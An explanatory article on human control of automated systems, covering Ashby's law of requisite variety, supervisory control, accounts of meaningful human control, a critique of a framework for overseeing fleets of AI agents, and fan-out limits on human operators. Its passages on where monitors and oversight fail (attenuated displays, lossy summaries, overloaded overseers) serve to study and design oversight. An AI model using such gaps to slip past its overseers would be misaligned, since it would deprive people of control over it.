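# Human control of complex automated systems: variety, redundancy and monitoring

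## What does it mean for a person to control a system that acts by itself?

Human control of automated systems means deciding what a machine should achieve, monitoring what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Much of the vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things, which took shape in the 1940s and 1950s. Engineers and psychologists took up the subject when computers began to run aircraft and power stations. Philosophers and lawyers joined them later, over autonomous weapons and AI. The difficulty has stayed much the same. A machine may act faster or in more places at once than the person in charge of it can, or in ways too complicated for one person to follow.

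A railway signalman can face this difficulty without any computer. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) imagined a signalman with several trains entering his section at once. Each train would be easy to handle alone, but the hard part is handling them all as a single pattern. Ashby argued that even this complex job has the same few parts as a thermostat's job.

A *disturbance* is anything that would push the system out of its acceptable range if nobody responded. For the signalman, it is the particular set of trains that arrives, including their spacing and timing. His *responses* are the patterns in which he sets signals and points. The track layout and the mechanics of trains, which he has to take as given, then determine the *outcome*, which is how the trains move relative to one another and out of his section. The *essential variables* are the quantities that must stay within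 limits for that outcome to be acceptable. Ashby names one requirement, "no collision", and adds that there will probably be others (delay is an obvious candidate). The *regulator* is whatever responds to the disturbances to keep the essential variables within limits, here the signalman with his levers. *Variety* is the number of distinguishable states in a set. A busier timetable increases the variety of the disturbances, and a signal box with more levers allows more variety in the responses.

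Later in the book, Ashby returns to the signalman and describes him working in fog. The signalman knows that fog has come, but he cannot see where his trains are, so he has lost much of his control even though his levers still work.

Ashby also distinguishes regulation from control. Regulation means holding an outcome steady against disturbances, and control means choosing which outcome to hold. Control depends on regulation. A railway manager's decision that the express goes first takes effect only if somebody in the signal box copes with the late freight train. Automation often splits the two, with the machine doing most of the regulating while a person keeps, or hopes to keep, the choice of target.

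### The control loop and the supervisor

Regulation is a loop, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reduces to sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated for as long as the goal remains. Each round of sensing also detects the effects of the last intervention. A weakness at any step undermines the whole loop. For example, a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater.

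Control loops differ in how early they receive warning of a disturbance. In one of Ashby's examples, a mouse runs for its hole when the cat approaches, before the claws strike. A thermostat in a water-bath cannot detect someone approaching with a cold flask, so it reacts only once the water has started to cool. A regulator of that kind can prevent large errors only by allowing small ones, which is less acceptable when controlling trains than when heating a water-bath.

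In *supervisory control*, a machine runs the control loop and a person oversees the machine, setting goals, watching, and intervening when needed. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn general directions into detailed work and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, give the term a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, the computer closes a loop through its own sensors and effectors, and can act on new information under a blanket authorization. In the loose sense, it only condenses data for display, or expands a command into detailed actions without checking the result. In both cases the supervisor sees and acts through the computer, and so may not know which is happening.

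Sheridan and Hennessy divide the human's role into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the experience. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate quickly, while lessons feed back into plans only at long intervals. In his short essay *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. That seems right, since a person can know that something is wrong without knowing what it is. The simplest case in the workshop report is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the doors. The elaborate case was nuclear power plants, where electronics triggered the emergency systems when conditions were extremely abnormal, and people took the follow-up actions and dealt with milder failures by themselves.

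The person who supervises the system while it runs is its *operator*. Where the task is to review decisions, *overseer* is the better word.

### Approving, watching and setting rules beforehand

People in this field often say that a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux distinguish the two by the person's causal role. With a person in the loop, the process produces no output without that person's contribution. With a person on the loop, the process produces output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. The easiest way to tell them apart is to suppose that the person falls asleep, which would stop the first process but not the second.

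Correction can also come late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read through records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. The tutors are on the loop, but they review each answer after the student has read it, so their corrections can help only with later answers.

One system may use several of these arrangements. An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task through many actions of its own, such as running code or sending messages. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of specifications for coding agents. Thirty-six percent of the specifications required human approval somewhere, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, directed at outside parties or carried out on live systems. For the rest, a person might watch a dashboard and step in on exceptions, or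 let the agent work alone with occasional guidance.

People can keep control of a system without intervening while it runs, if they have set its rules well beforehand. Whether that is ever enough is disputed in the case of autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarizes the dispute. Roorda holds that careful planning and choice of means under existing NATO targeting procedures can preserve human control. O'Connell and Asaro answer that a human operator must make a decision close in time to each individual attack. A rule made in advance gets more thought, but it covers only the situations its makers foresaw. Someone who approves each action on the spot can take account of the actual situation, provided they have the time and information to judge it.

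Talk of humans "in the loop" can easily obscure whether they understand what the system is doing. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of this language, identifies a distinction between a control loop and an information loop in earlier work by Endsley and Kiris. A person may be able to stop a machine without knowing what it is doing.

### Three accounts of control

Chin and colleagues start from what people want. Somebody is in control, in their definition, who can set goals that are plausibly within reach and then achieve them reliably, so long as the goals would not have come about by themselves. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens without any action, and nobody who merely hopes to win the lottery controls the draw. Being in control takes four things on this account:

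- the ability to set goals and to change them
- a working control loop
- enough variety in the available responses for the disturbances that occur
- subsystems whose own goals fit the larger one

This definition adds a distinction between control over a machine and control over the things people care about. People can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court. However, Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, so somebody still has to decide how much reliability is enough.

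Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who are concerned with responsibility, begin by observing that a person can be in the loop without having control. Someone whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on decides nothing. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* makes a similar point about people who remain technically in the loop, or legally liable, but cannot steer the system where they want it to go. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore propose two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate.

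Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. This is a counterfactual test: if the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. A system can produce good results and still fail it. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

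The *tracing* condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one human being in the chain of design and operation. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), that person must understand the system's capabilities and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for its behaviour. Designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers count as well as operators, and so do their reasons. Including so many people is useful for large systems, but it leaves room to argue over whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can meet their conditions for meaningful control and still serve bad ends.

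In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the individual overseer, whose job they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that an effective overseer needs four things. The first is *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button provides none. The second is *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognize an imminent risk and the action that would avert it. The third is *self-control*, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Overseers lose it if, for example, monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, the overseer needs *fitting intentions*, because a racist who oversees a university admissions system may have all the power and knowledge the job requires and use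 them to make the system's decisions worse.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Their list is the most practical of the three accounts because it separates failures that need different remedies, such as an unclear display and a broken stop button. It is also a demanding standard against which to measure a legal duty of oversight.

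The accounts can disagree about the same case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the collision-avoidance systems that make an airliner swerve when another aircraft comes dangerously close. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to the system, although the pilot can override it. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the pilot is then a weak overseer, because there is little time to learn or do much. By the definition of Chin and colleagues, the pilot may be well in control of the goal that matters, a safe arrival. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the pilot's earlier duty to check that the system would allow the right action, or to have others check it. The pilot relied on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for this, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible for a crash instead of the pilot. None of these verdicts is wrong, because they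 answer different questions, and much confusion about whether a human is "in control" comes from not stating which question is being asked.

### Degrees and levels

In all three accounts, control comes in degrees. Sterz and colleagues call an overseer "effective" if they are effective enough for the context. Chin and colleagues rule out absolute control because no loop is perfect and no system has a response to everything.

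Control also comes in levels. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock across a hillside without directing each sheep. Their example of a delivery company is closer to today's machines. The company chooses routes and schedules, and the drivers decide how to drive. A dispatcher can control the fleet, in the sense of getting the parcels delivered, without steering any of the vehicles. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the same arrangement in engineering, where one supervisor with one computer may serve many low-level control systems. They conjecture that the more levels a command passes through, the more likely an inappropriate command is to end in loss of control, unless the subordinates interpret it sensibly on the spot. The dispatcher's control therefore depends on the competence of the driver, whether that is a person or a machine.

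Giving the drivers more freedom helps them deal with closed roads and awkward customers, but it also gives them more ways to depart from what the company wants. Chin and colleagues see this as a general trade-off, because rules that prevent such departures usually also limit how subordinates can respond to problems.

A system that satisfies a person's reasons at one level may fail to satisfy them at another. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) sorts a driver's reasons into moral (respecting regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). A car might overtake as smoothly as its driver likes while taking the driver to the wrong town. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes this in terms of tracking, where a system can follow a person's immediate intentions perfectly but fail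 to follow the more distant ones behind them.

### Provisions for failure

Some part of the loop will eventually fail, and the practical means of control are mostly ways to prepare for that. A *monitor* is a person or device that watches a system and raises an alarm, asks for review or stops it. If the dispatcher's vehicles drive themselves, for example, a monitor could be software that reports when a vehicle is standing still in traffic. A *safe state* is a condition that the system can enter and hold without causing harm while people decide what to do. A car can often reach a safe state by pulling off the road, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop.

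*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss a problem the machine does not flag, despite evidence to the contrary. For example, a dispatcher might trust a screen that shows no problem over a caller who reports a blocked junction.

*Redundancy* means having more parts, people or checks than the task needs when everything works, such as a second dispatcher or a spare radio link. It protects against failures that affect one part at a time. A *common-cause failure* disables several supposedly independent parts together. For example, a power cut would disable both radio links if they shared a power supply.

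The dispatcher can also limit the situations they have to handle, for instance by keeping the fleet off the roads in snow. This is called *variety reduction*. It matters because, under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the range of outcomes a regulator can guarantee depends on the range of responses it has.

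## What does the law of requisite variety prove?

Ashby derived his law from a game between two players who can both see the same table. One player, D, stands for the disturbances and picks a row. The other, R, stands for the regulator. R sees which row D has picked and then picks a column. The letter where row and column cross is the outcome. Ashby began with a table that favours R as much as possible:

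| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

To get the outcome *a* every time, R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could just as easily get *b* every time, or *c*. So R, or anyone who gives R orders, can choose the outcome whatever D does.

In Ashby's larger table, shown with its columns reordered, D has nine moves and R still has three:

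| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | k | f | f |
| **2** | f | k | e |
| **3** | a | m | k |
| **4** | b | b | b |
| **5** | c | c | q |
| **6** | m | h | h |
| **7** | d | j | d |
| **8** | j | a | p |
| **9** | h | l | n |

The theorem depends on no letter appearing twice in the same column, a condition this table meets. If R always plays the same column, the nine disturbances therefore produce nine different outcomes, and R can reduce that number only by changing columns. Ashby proved that in any such table with r rows and c columns, R can never get the number of different outcomes below r/c. This is because each outcome appears at most once per column, so it can serve at most c rows.

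1. R has to pick one entry in each row, which makes r entries in all.
2. Take any outcome, say *h*. It appears at most once in each column, so it appears at most c times in the whole table.
3. R can therefore get *h* in at most c rows, and the same is true of every other outcome.
4. If R's plan leaves m different outcomes, those outcomes serve at most m × c rows between them.
5. They have to serve all r rows. So m × c is at least r, and m is at least r/c.

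Here r/c is 9/3, so at least three outcomes remain. R can get *k* in the first three rows by playing α, β and γ in turn, but that uses all three columns, and row 4 forces a new outcome. R cannot reach three outcomes in this table, because row 4 contains only *b* and the letters in row 5 appear in no other row. The best plan leaves five outcomes, for example *k*, *b*, *c*, *h* and *j*. The theorem gives a minimum for every such table, but the best achievable result in a particular table may be considerably higher.

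Ashby remarked that the law "owes nothing to experiment", since it concerns only the possible arrangements of a rectangular table, so no new device or material can overturn it. For the same reason, it gives no information about a real signal box or AI system until somebody has worked out which disturbances and responses lead to which outcomes.

### Bits and buffers

With variety in bits, division turns into subtraction. Write V(D) for the variety of the disturbances, V(R) for that of the responses and V(O) for that of the outcomes. The theorem becomes

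V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Nine disturbances have 3.17 bits of variety and three responses have 1.58 bits, so at least 1.58 bits, or three outcomes, must remain. Each doubling of the available responses can at best halve the number of outcomes.

Outside the table, the condition about repeated letters often fails, because many disturbances come to nothing. A light gust of wind does not change where a freight train goes or when it arrives. Ashby therefore added a correction. Suppose an outcome can appear up to k times in a column (k is now a number, not an entry in the table). One outcome can then serve up to k × c rows, and the same counting gives

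V(O) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R).

The term log k is the variety that the surroundings or the system's own construction absorb without R changing its response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering. For example, a tortoise's shell buffers it against bites, so the tortoise does not need to tell one bite from another.

### The regulator as a channel

Real disturbances are not all equally common. Shannon's entropy, written H, allows for this by measuring the average uncertainty, in bits, about which of several things will happen. When all are equally likely, it equals the logarithm of their number. Ashby proved his law again in these terms. In present-day notation, H(D|R) is the uncertainty that remains about the disturbance once the response is known, and E is the outcome. The condition on the columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that, given the response,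 the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof then takes three steps.

1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides equal the joint uncertainty about D and R.
2. H(E|R) is at least as large as H(D|R), so H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R). The right-hand side is the joint uncertainty about R and E, which cannot exceed H(R) + H(E).
3. Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

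The bracket is the *mutual information* between disturbance and response, I(D;R), which measures how much information the responses carry about the disturbances. It reaches its maximum, H(R), only when the disturbance completely determines the response. An operator who pulls levers at random produces varied responses, but they have zero mutual information with the disturbances and so provide no regulation. The entropy version is more informative here than the table, in which R always sees D's move.

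Anything in the response that depends on the disturbance has to pass through the regulator, from its sensors to its levers. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. Shannon had already proved a similar limit in his Theorem 10: a channel used to correct a noisy message can remove no more noise than the amount of information it can carry. The disturbance corresponds to the noise, the regulator to the correction channel, and the message to be delivered is that nothing has changed. Ashby recalled in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991) that this connection was recognized only after the law itself.

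An exercise in Ashby's book applies the law of requisite variety to a ship. A telegraph from the bridge can order one of nine speeds, at most once every five seconds, which is log₂ 9 divided by 5, or 0.63 bits a second. The wheel can set the rudder to one of fifty positions every second, which is 5.64 bits a second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that ships normally manage with these controls, so Ashby infers that gusts, traffic, shoals and other disturbances do not normally amount to more than 6.3 bits a second. This limit can apply only to disturbances that need a response, since a heavy hull absorbs many others.

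In another exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the enemy's ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, complete regulation would be impossible, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. He may still win, since winning does not require a separate response to every movement of every division.

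Successful regulation also hides the disturbances. Ashby compares the temperature records of two water-baths and prefers the bath whose record gives no clue to what people have been putting in the water. The better a machine regulates, the less a supervisor can learn about the disturbances from its results, so the supervisor needs some other way to see them.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

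In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They called a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. Their conclusion applies to the simplest regulator that does this.

Conant and Ashby start with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two different ways, with two different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome, so the best regulator never gets different outcomes from the same state. If it still uses several responses to a state, they all lead to the same outcome, and all but one are unnecessary. Removing the unnecessary ones leaves exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to responses a model.

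Another of Ashby's exercises shows how little such a model can contain. A butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can give sherry to either man and gin to Mrs. B. This rule is a model of the guests in Conant and Ashby's sense, although it does not distinguish Mr. A from Mr. C, a kind of simplification that mathematicians call a homomorphism. The butler could follow the rule from a card without knowing anything else about the guests.

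Critics, including the mathematician John Baez, have objected that the proof does not support the title. The "model" in the proof is only a list of responses, which doesn't let anyone predict what the system will do next, as a model in the usual sense would. If one response is best in every state, the list contains no information about the system. The theorem also leaves out regulators that are more complicated than they need to be, which must include most human ones. Finally, it counts a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, even though that outcome may be bad.

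Later writers have used Conant and Ashby's theorem to support more than it proves. Chin and colleagues cite it when they argue that a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment, and then add that good decisions must take account of later effects as well as immediate ones. That is sound advice, especially where an intervention can feed back on itself and make things worse, but the theorem covers only single responses to states that the regulator already knows. Even a true model does not guarantee foresight. In *Requisite Complexity*, a modern commentary on the 1970 paper, Crutchfield lists prediction among the things that twentieth-century mathematics showed to be inherently difficult, and gives chaotic dynamics as an example.

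### What is one bit of information worth?

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd approached the matter from physics in the early 2000s. They compared controllers that act without any information about the system's state, such as a timer that turns the heating on at six every morning, with controllers that use such information, such as a thermostat. Let X be the state of the system beforehand, A the controller's action and Y the state afterwards. Their result is

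H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve from any starting conditions. Each bit of information about the system therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

The reasoning is close to Ashby's. On the occasions when the controller takes one particular action, it does what a blind controller could have done, so it reduces the entropy by at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B. Since H(X|A) equals H(X) − I(X;A), and H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), it follows that H(Y) ≥ H(X) − I(X;A) − B. B has the same role as the buffering term in Ashby's law. The controller may reduce the entropy by less than this bound allows, because even perfect information doesn't help if its actions have no effect.

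The alignment researcher John Wentworth has asked a question that sounds almost the same: how many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock? Optimization here means steering the world toward preferred outcomes. It can be measured by how unlikely an outcome at least that good would be by chance, so a result with one chance in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. By this measure, one bit of observation can unlock far more than one bit of optimization.

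Suppose a safe has 2²⁰ possible codes, about a million, and a coin toss has decided which of two particular codes opens it. A random guess has one chance in 2²⁰ of being right, so opening the safe counts as 20 bits of optimization. A person who knows the two codes but not the result of the toss will open it half the time, for an average of 10 bits. If they learn the result, they will open it every time, for 20 bits. One bit of observation has therefore added ten bits of optimization, and it would add more if the code were longer. The same observation has reduced the uncertainty about whether the safe opens from one bit to zero, which is the most that Touchette and Lloyd's bound allows for one bit of observation.

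The two measures differ because entropy depends only on how predictable the outcome is, so a safe that never opens also has zero entropy. The example also shows why a warning light can be so valuable despite carrying very little information. An operator who has prepared the right responses in advance may need nothing more.

### Must a controller be as complex as what it controls?

A controller does not always need as much variety as the thing it controls, or as the disturbances it faces, though people often quote Ashby's law as if it did. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that this stronger version of the law ignores buffering. Its example is a bacterium that has only two actions, which are to increase or decrease its random movement. The bacterium still finds food and avoids poisons in an environment full of different dangers and opportunities, because blind movement is usually enough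 to carry it somewhere better. Counting only two actions slightly understates the bacterium's variety, since it chooses repeatedly and ten choices in a row make 1,024 possible sequences, but it is still far simpler than its surroundings.

The popular version also counts every state of the system, including differences that nobody cares about. In practice, it is better to ask how many disturbances a single response can handle. If there are r disturbances, and no response gives an acceptable result for more than m of them, the regulator needs at least r/m responses. The popular version is the special case in which m is one. The butler's sherry suits two guests, so he needs two drinks for three people. As Ashby pointed out, a press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in distance and lighting needs twenty camera settings, but the camera does not have to be as complicated as the people it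 photographs.

The variety a controller needs therefore depends on how much it has to achieve. A signalman who only had to prevent collisions could respond to a huge number of train patterns by setting every signal to danger. If he also has to keep the trains on time, he needs many more responses. So a person who only has to prevent disaster may be able to oversee a machine that is far too complicated for them to run well.

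Having enough variety also doesn't guarantee success. A butler with whisky, rum and vodka has three drinks for three guests but can please none of them. Another of Ashby's tables has five rows and four columns, with so many repeated letters that the corrected law sets no limit. R can always get *a*, but two of the rows contain no *b*, and *c* appears nowhere, so R cannot count on *b* and can never get *c*. This makes it hard to accept the advice, also from Principia Cybernetica Web, to always try to maximize a system's internal variety. Extra responses help only if they suit the disturbances that occur, and somebody or something still has to choose among them in time.

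Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its *intrinsic variety*, from what it will do, its *effective variety*. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard has less effective variety than intrinsic variety if somebody has configured it never to run at full power. Variety also has a time dimension. A democracy with plenty of candidates may still correct its mistakes too late if its elections are too far apart. Chin and colleagues take Ashby's law to apply to effective variety. The entropy version of the law supports this, and also requires the responses to depend on the disturbances. In a control room, the most important thing is therefore that staff press different buttons when different things go wrong, followed by how many buttons they use, and then by how many are on the panel.

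Ashby boldly applied the law to Hitler's control over Germany, which people commonly described as total. He calculated that, as regulation, it amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the claim still had to be tested and that its main virtue for now was its exactness. The figure leaves out the ministers, officials and police who did most of the regulating on Hitler's behalf.

The end of the same book explains how such help works. Suppose a water-bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between warmer and cooler, which makes 36,500 bits of decisions a year. Someone who builds a thermostat by making design choices worth 1,000 bits multiplies their own contribution by about 36. The rest comes from the water, whose temperature the thermostat receives directly rather than through the person. Ashby's law limits the regulation a channel can provide to what it can carry,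 but it allows people to add other channels.

### Does human oversight of AI agents fail mathematically?

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law to companies that run large numbers of AI agents. They propose an inequality that oversight has to satisfy:

human variety × engineered gain ≥ agents' variety.

The gain comes from tools and procedures such as automated triage, summaries, AI-assisted supervision and rules that send only exceptions to a person. The inequality must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. This is sensible, because an overseer can't save unused attention from a quiet night for a crisis in the morning. Telukunta and colleagues argue that the agents' variety grows combinatorially with their number, their tools and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety is fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".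 They call it a paradox that the easier a company makes it to deploy new agents, the sooner it outgrows its own oversight. If the inequality does not hold, they want the company to stop the deployment.

They also give an entropy version, H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system. This version can't distinguish adequate oversight from inadequate oversight, because it holds for every overseer. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the agents' behaviour and the oversight, which can never exceed H(O). Even for an overseer that never acts, the inequality holds, with both sides equal to zero. A useful condition would have to limit the uncertainty that remains in the outcomes. Following Ashby, if buffering absorbs K bits and people can tolerate T bits of variation in the results, the mutual information between the oversight and the agents'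 behaviour must be at least H(A) − K − T bits.

The version with the gain can fail, so it is a substantive requirement. But getting from there to "fails mathematically" requires several assumptions beyond Ashby's theorem.

The law assumes that different behaviour by the agents calls for different responses. But two agents that write the same polite email in different words add to the variety without giving an overseer more to do. The buffering term, which covers variation that needs no response, might account for most of what a large fleet of agents does in a day or for little of it, depending on the work.

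The word "combinatorially" can also mislead. A hundred agents with eight possible behaviours each have 8¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits, but specifying one of them takes only 300 bits. Doubling the number of agents squares the number of combinations but only doubles the number of bits. If an overseer can deal with the agents one at a time, the work grows roughly in proportion to their number. Combinations become a problem when agents affect one another, for instance through a shared memory, and Telukunta and colleagues are right to single this out. In their own model, the interaction between pairs of agents grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of agents.

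Human variety, the range of responses a person can make, may not be fixed either, since it depends on how much time people have, how well they know the system and what the screen shows them. A stop button gives a person one response that works in a great many situations, although stopping may have serious drawbacks.

The gain is even harder to define because it combines two kinds of help. A summary cannot contain more information about the agents than the records it summarizes, and if it leaves out the detail that mattered, the overseer has less to read but also knows less. An automated supervisor that blocks a bad action by itself adds a new channel, as the thermostat does. Multiplying human variety by one number hides this difference. Telukunta and colleagues also state the inequality without a unit. If variety is a count of possible responses, a gain of two doubles the count, but if variety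 is measured in bits, the same gain squares the count.

The conclusion does follow from the assumptions. If a person's capacity stays fixed while the variety that needs separate responses keeps growing, that variety must eventually exceed the person's capacity. Whether this happens at ten agents or ten thousand is an empirical question.

Telukunta and colleagues present the inequality as a falsifiable design condition, but none of their three empirical studies estimates human variety, the gain or the agents' variety. The studies instead cover which safeguards exist and which were missing when something failed. In the first, they sorted 62 documented failures of AI agents by the level at which something had gone wrong. Oversight was the primary level in only two, though it also played a part in 36 of the 52 failures they traced mainly to the control of an individual agent. In the second, they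 examined the features of 22 software tools. In the third, they graded 35 publicly described deployments by the controls each company had disclosed. All 35 fell into the lowest band, because none gave public evidence of any control over interactions between agents.

An experiment could measure part of this. Ashby could calculate 6.3 bits a second because he could count the settings of a telegraph and a wheel. For overseers, an experimenter could introduce sixteen kinds of fault, equally often and in random order, and record the responses. If the overseers reliably gave each kind of fault its own correct response, their oversight would amount to four bits per fault. If they could only sort the faults into four equal groups, it would amount to two bits, however many controls they had. Telukunta and colleagues already recommend fault-injection drills to check that safeguards work, and the same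 drills could supply these figures. The results would depend on how quickly the faults arrived and how many machines each person had to watch.

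## How can a few people oversee many machines?

Stafford Beer, a British operations researcher, turned Ashby's law into advice for managers in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). A business can go wrong in far more ways than its manager can respond to, and Beer described two ways to close this gap. *Amplification* increases the controller's variety, so that one decision produces many suitable responses. *Attenuation* reduces the variety that reaches the controller. Beer thought the variety of the business and that of its manager would come into balance whether or not anyone planned it, so people should plan it to minimize damage and cost. Without a plan, for example, an operator who receives more alarms than they can read will ignore some of them without anyone having chosen which ones.

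Delegating routine responses is amplification, because one decision by an operator produces many corrections by a machine. In a power station, an operator might set the water level for a boiler and leave an automatic controller to adjust the feedwater valve hundreds of times an hour. But the operator no longer sees how far the valve has to open to hold that level. If a pipe develops a slow leak, the controller opens the valve a little further each hour, and the level on the screen stays normal until the valve can open no further.

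Grouping many signals into one display is attenuation. Suppose a display shows the average of forty temperature sensors. If thirty-nine read 60 degrees and one reads 100, the display shows 61. A display of the highest reading would reveal the hot spot, but it would look the same if all forty sensors read 100. The designer therefore decides in advance which differences the operator can respond to.

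Reporting only exceptions attenuates information more strongly. It discards every reading inside the limits, including a slow drift toward them and odd combinations of readings that are each acceptable alone. A missing report is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the plant is healthy or that a sensor has failed. Limits that keep the workload low on a normal day can still let many reports arrive at once when something goes wrong.

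To deal with reports that nobody answers, Beer proposed *algedonic alerts*, named from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. When a unit's performance departs far enough from what it is capable of, its manager receives an alert. If the manager does not fix the problem in time, the alert goes to the next level up. Beer also required each channel between managers and the operation to be able to carry more information in a given time than its source produces in that time, so a channel with plenty of capacity on average can still fail the requirement for an hour.

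### How much can one person handle?

One possible hard limit, from neuroscience, is the rate at which a person can process information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put it at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. The estimate draws on published data about reading, writing, playing video games and solving Rubik's Cubes, according to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*. Meister explained the calculation to The Transmitter with the example of a typist copying handwriting. In the next second the typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10.

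The figure of 10 bits a second counts only differences that change the result of the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out, pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. The figure therefore measures how fast a person chooses among options that the task has already set. It does not measure whether the choices are good, or how long a person needs to understand an unfamiliar fault.

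The controls of Ashby's ship, at 6.3 bits a second, would just fit within this limit. Most oversight uses far less. Someone who studies a camera image for thirty seconds and then answers yes or no supplies at most one bit, while the typist produces about 300 in the same time. So 10 bits a second would be much too high a value for human variety in the inequality that Telukunta and colleagues propose. The overseer spends nearly all of the thirty seconds finding out what is going on, and this time limits how many machines one person can oversee.

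### Fan-out

Robotics researchers measure the limit in time rather than bits. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced *neglect time* as a measure of a robot's autonomy. They also introduced *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can run at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time,

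which is the same as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the person takes to deal with it.

The formula can be derived from the case of an operator who attends to n robots in turn. Each robot runs alone while the operator deals with the other n − 1, so (n − 1) × interaction time must not exceed the neglect time. A robot that can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention allows a fan-out of ten.

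In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide *activity time* by interaction time and leave out the "plus one". Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. The result is the number of robots working at any moment. It is the same as with the "plus one" formula if a robot keeps working while the operator attends to it, and one lower if the robot stands idle during that time. A car moves the whole time its driver is steering and can hardly be left alone, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

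Olsen and Wood tested their version with simulated robots that had to reach targets among obstacles. They first tried to measure neglect time by putting a robot in a random place with a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results were consistently too high because, as videotapes showed, users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy goals when they did not trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time in actual use. To estimate fan-out, they gave each user more robots than anyone could reasonably handle and took the average number that were active.

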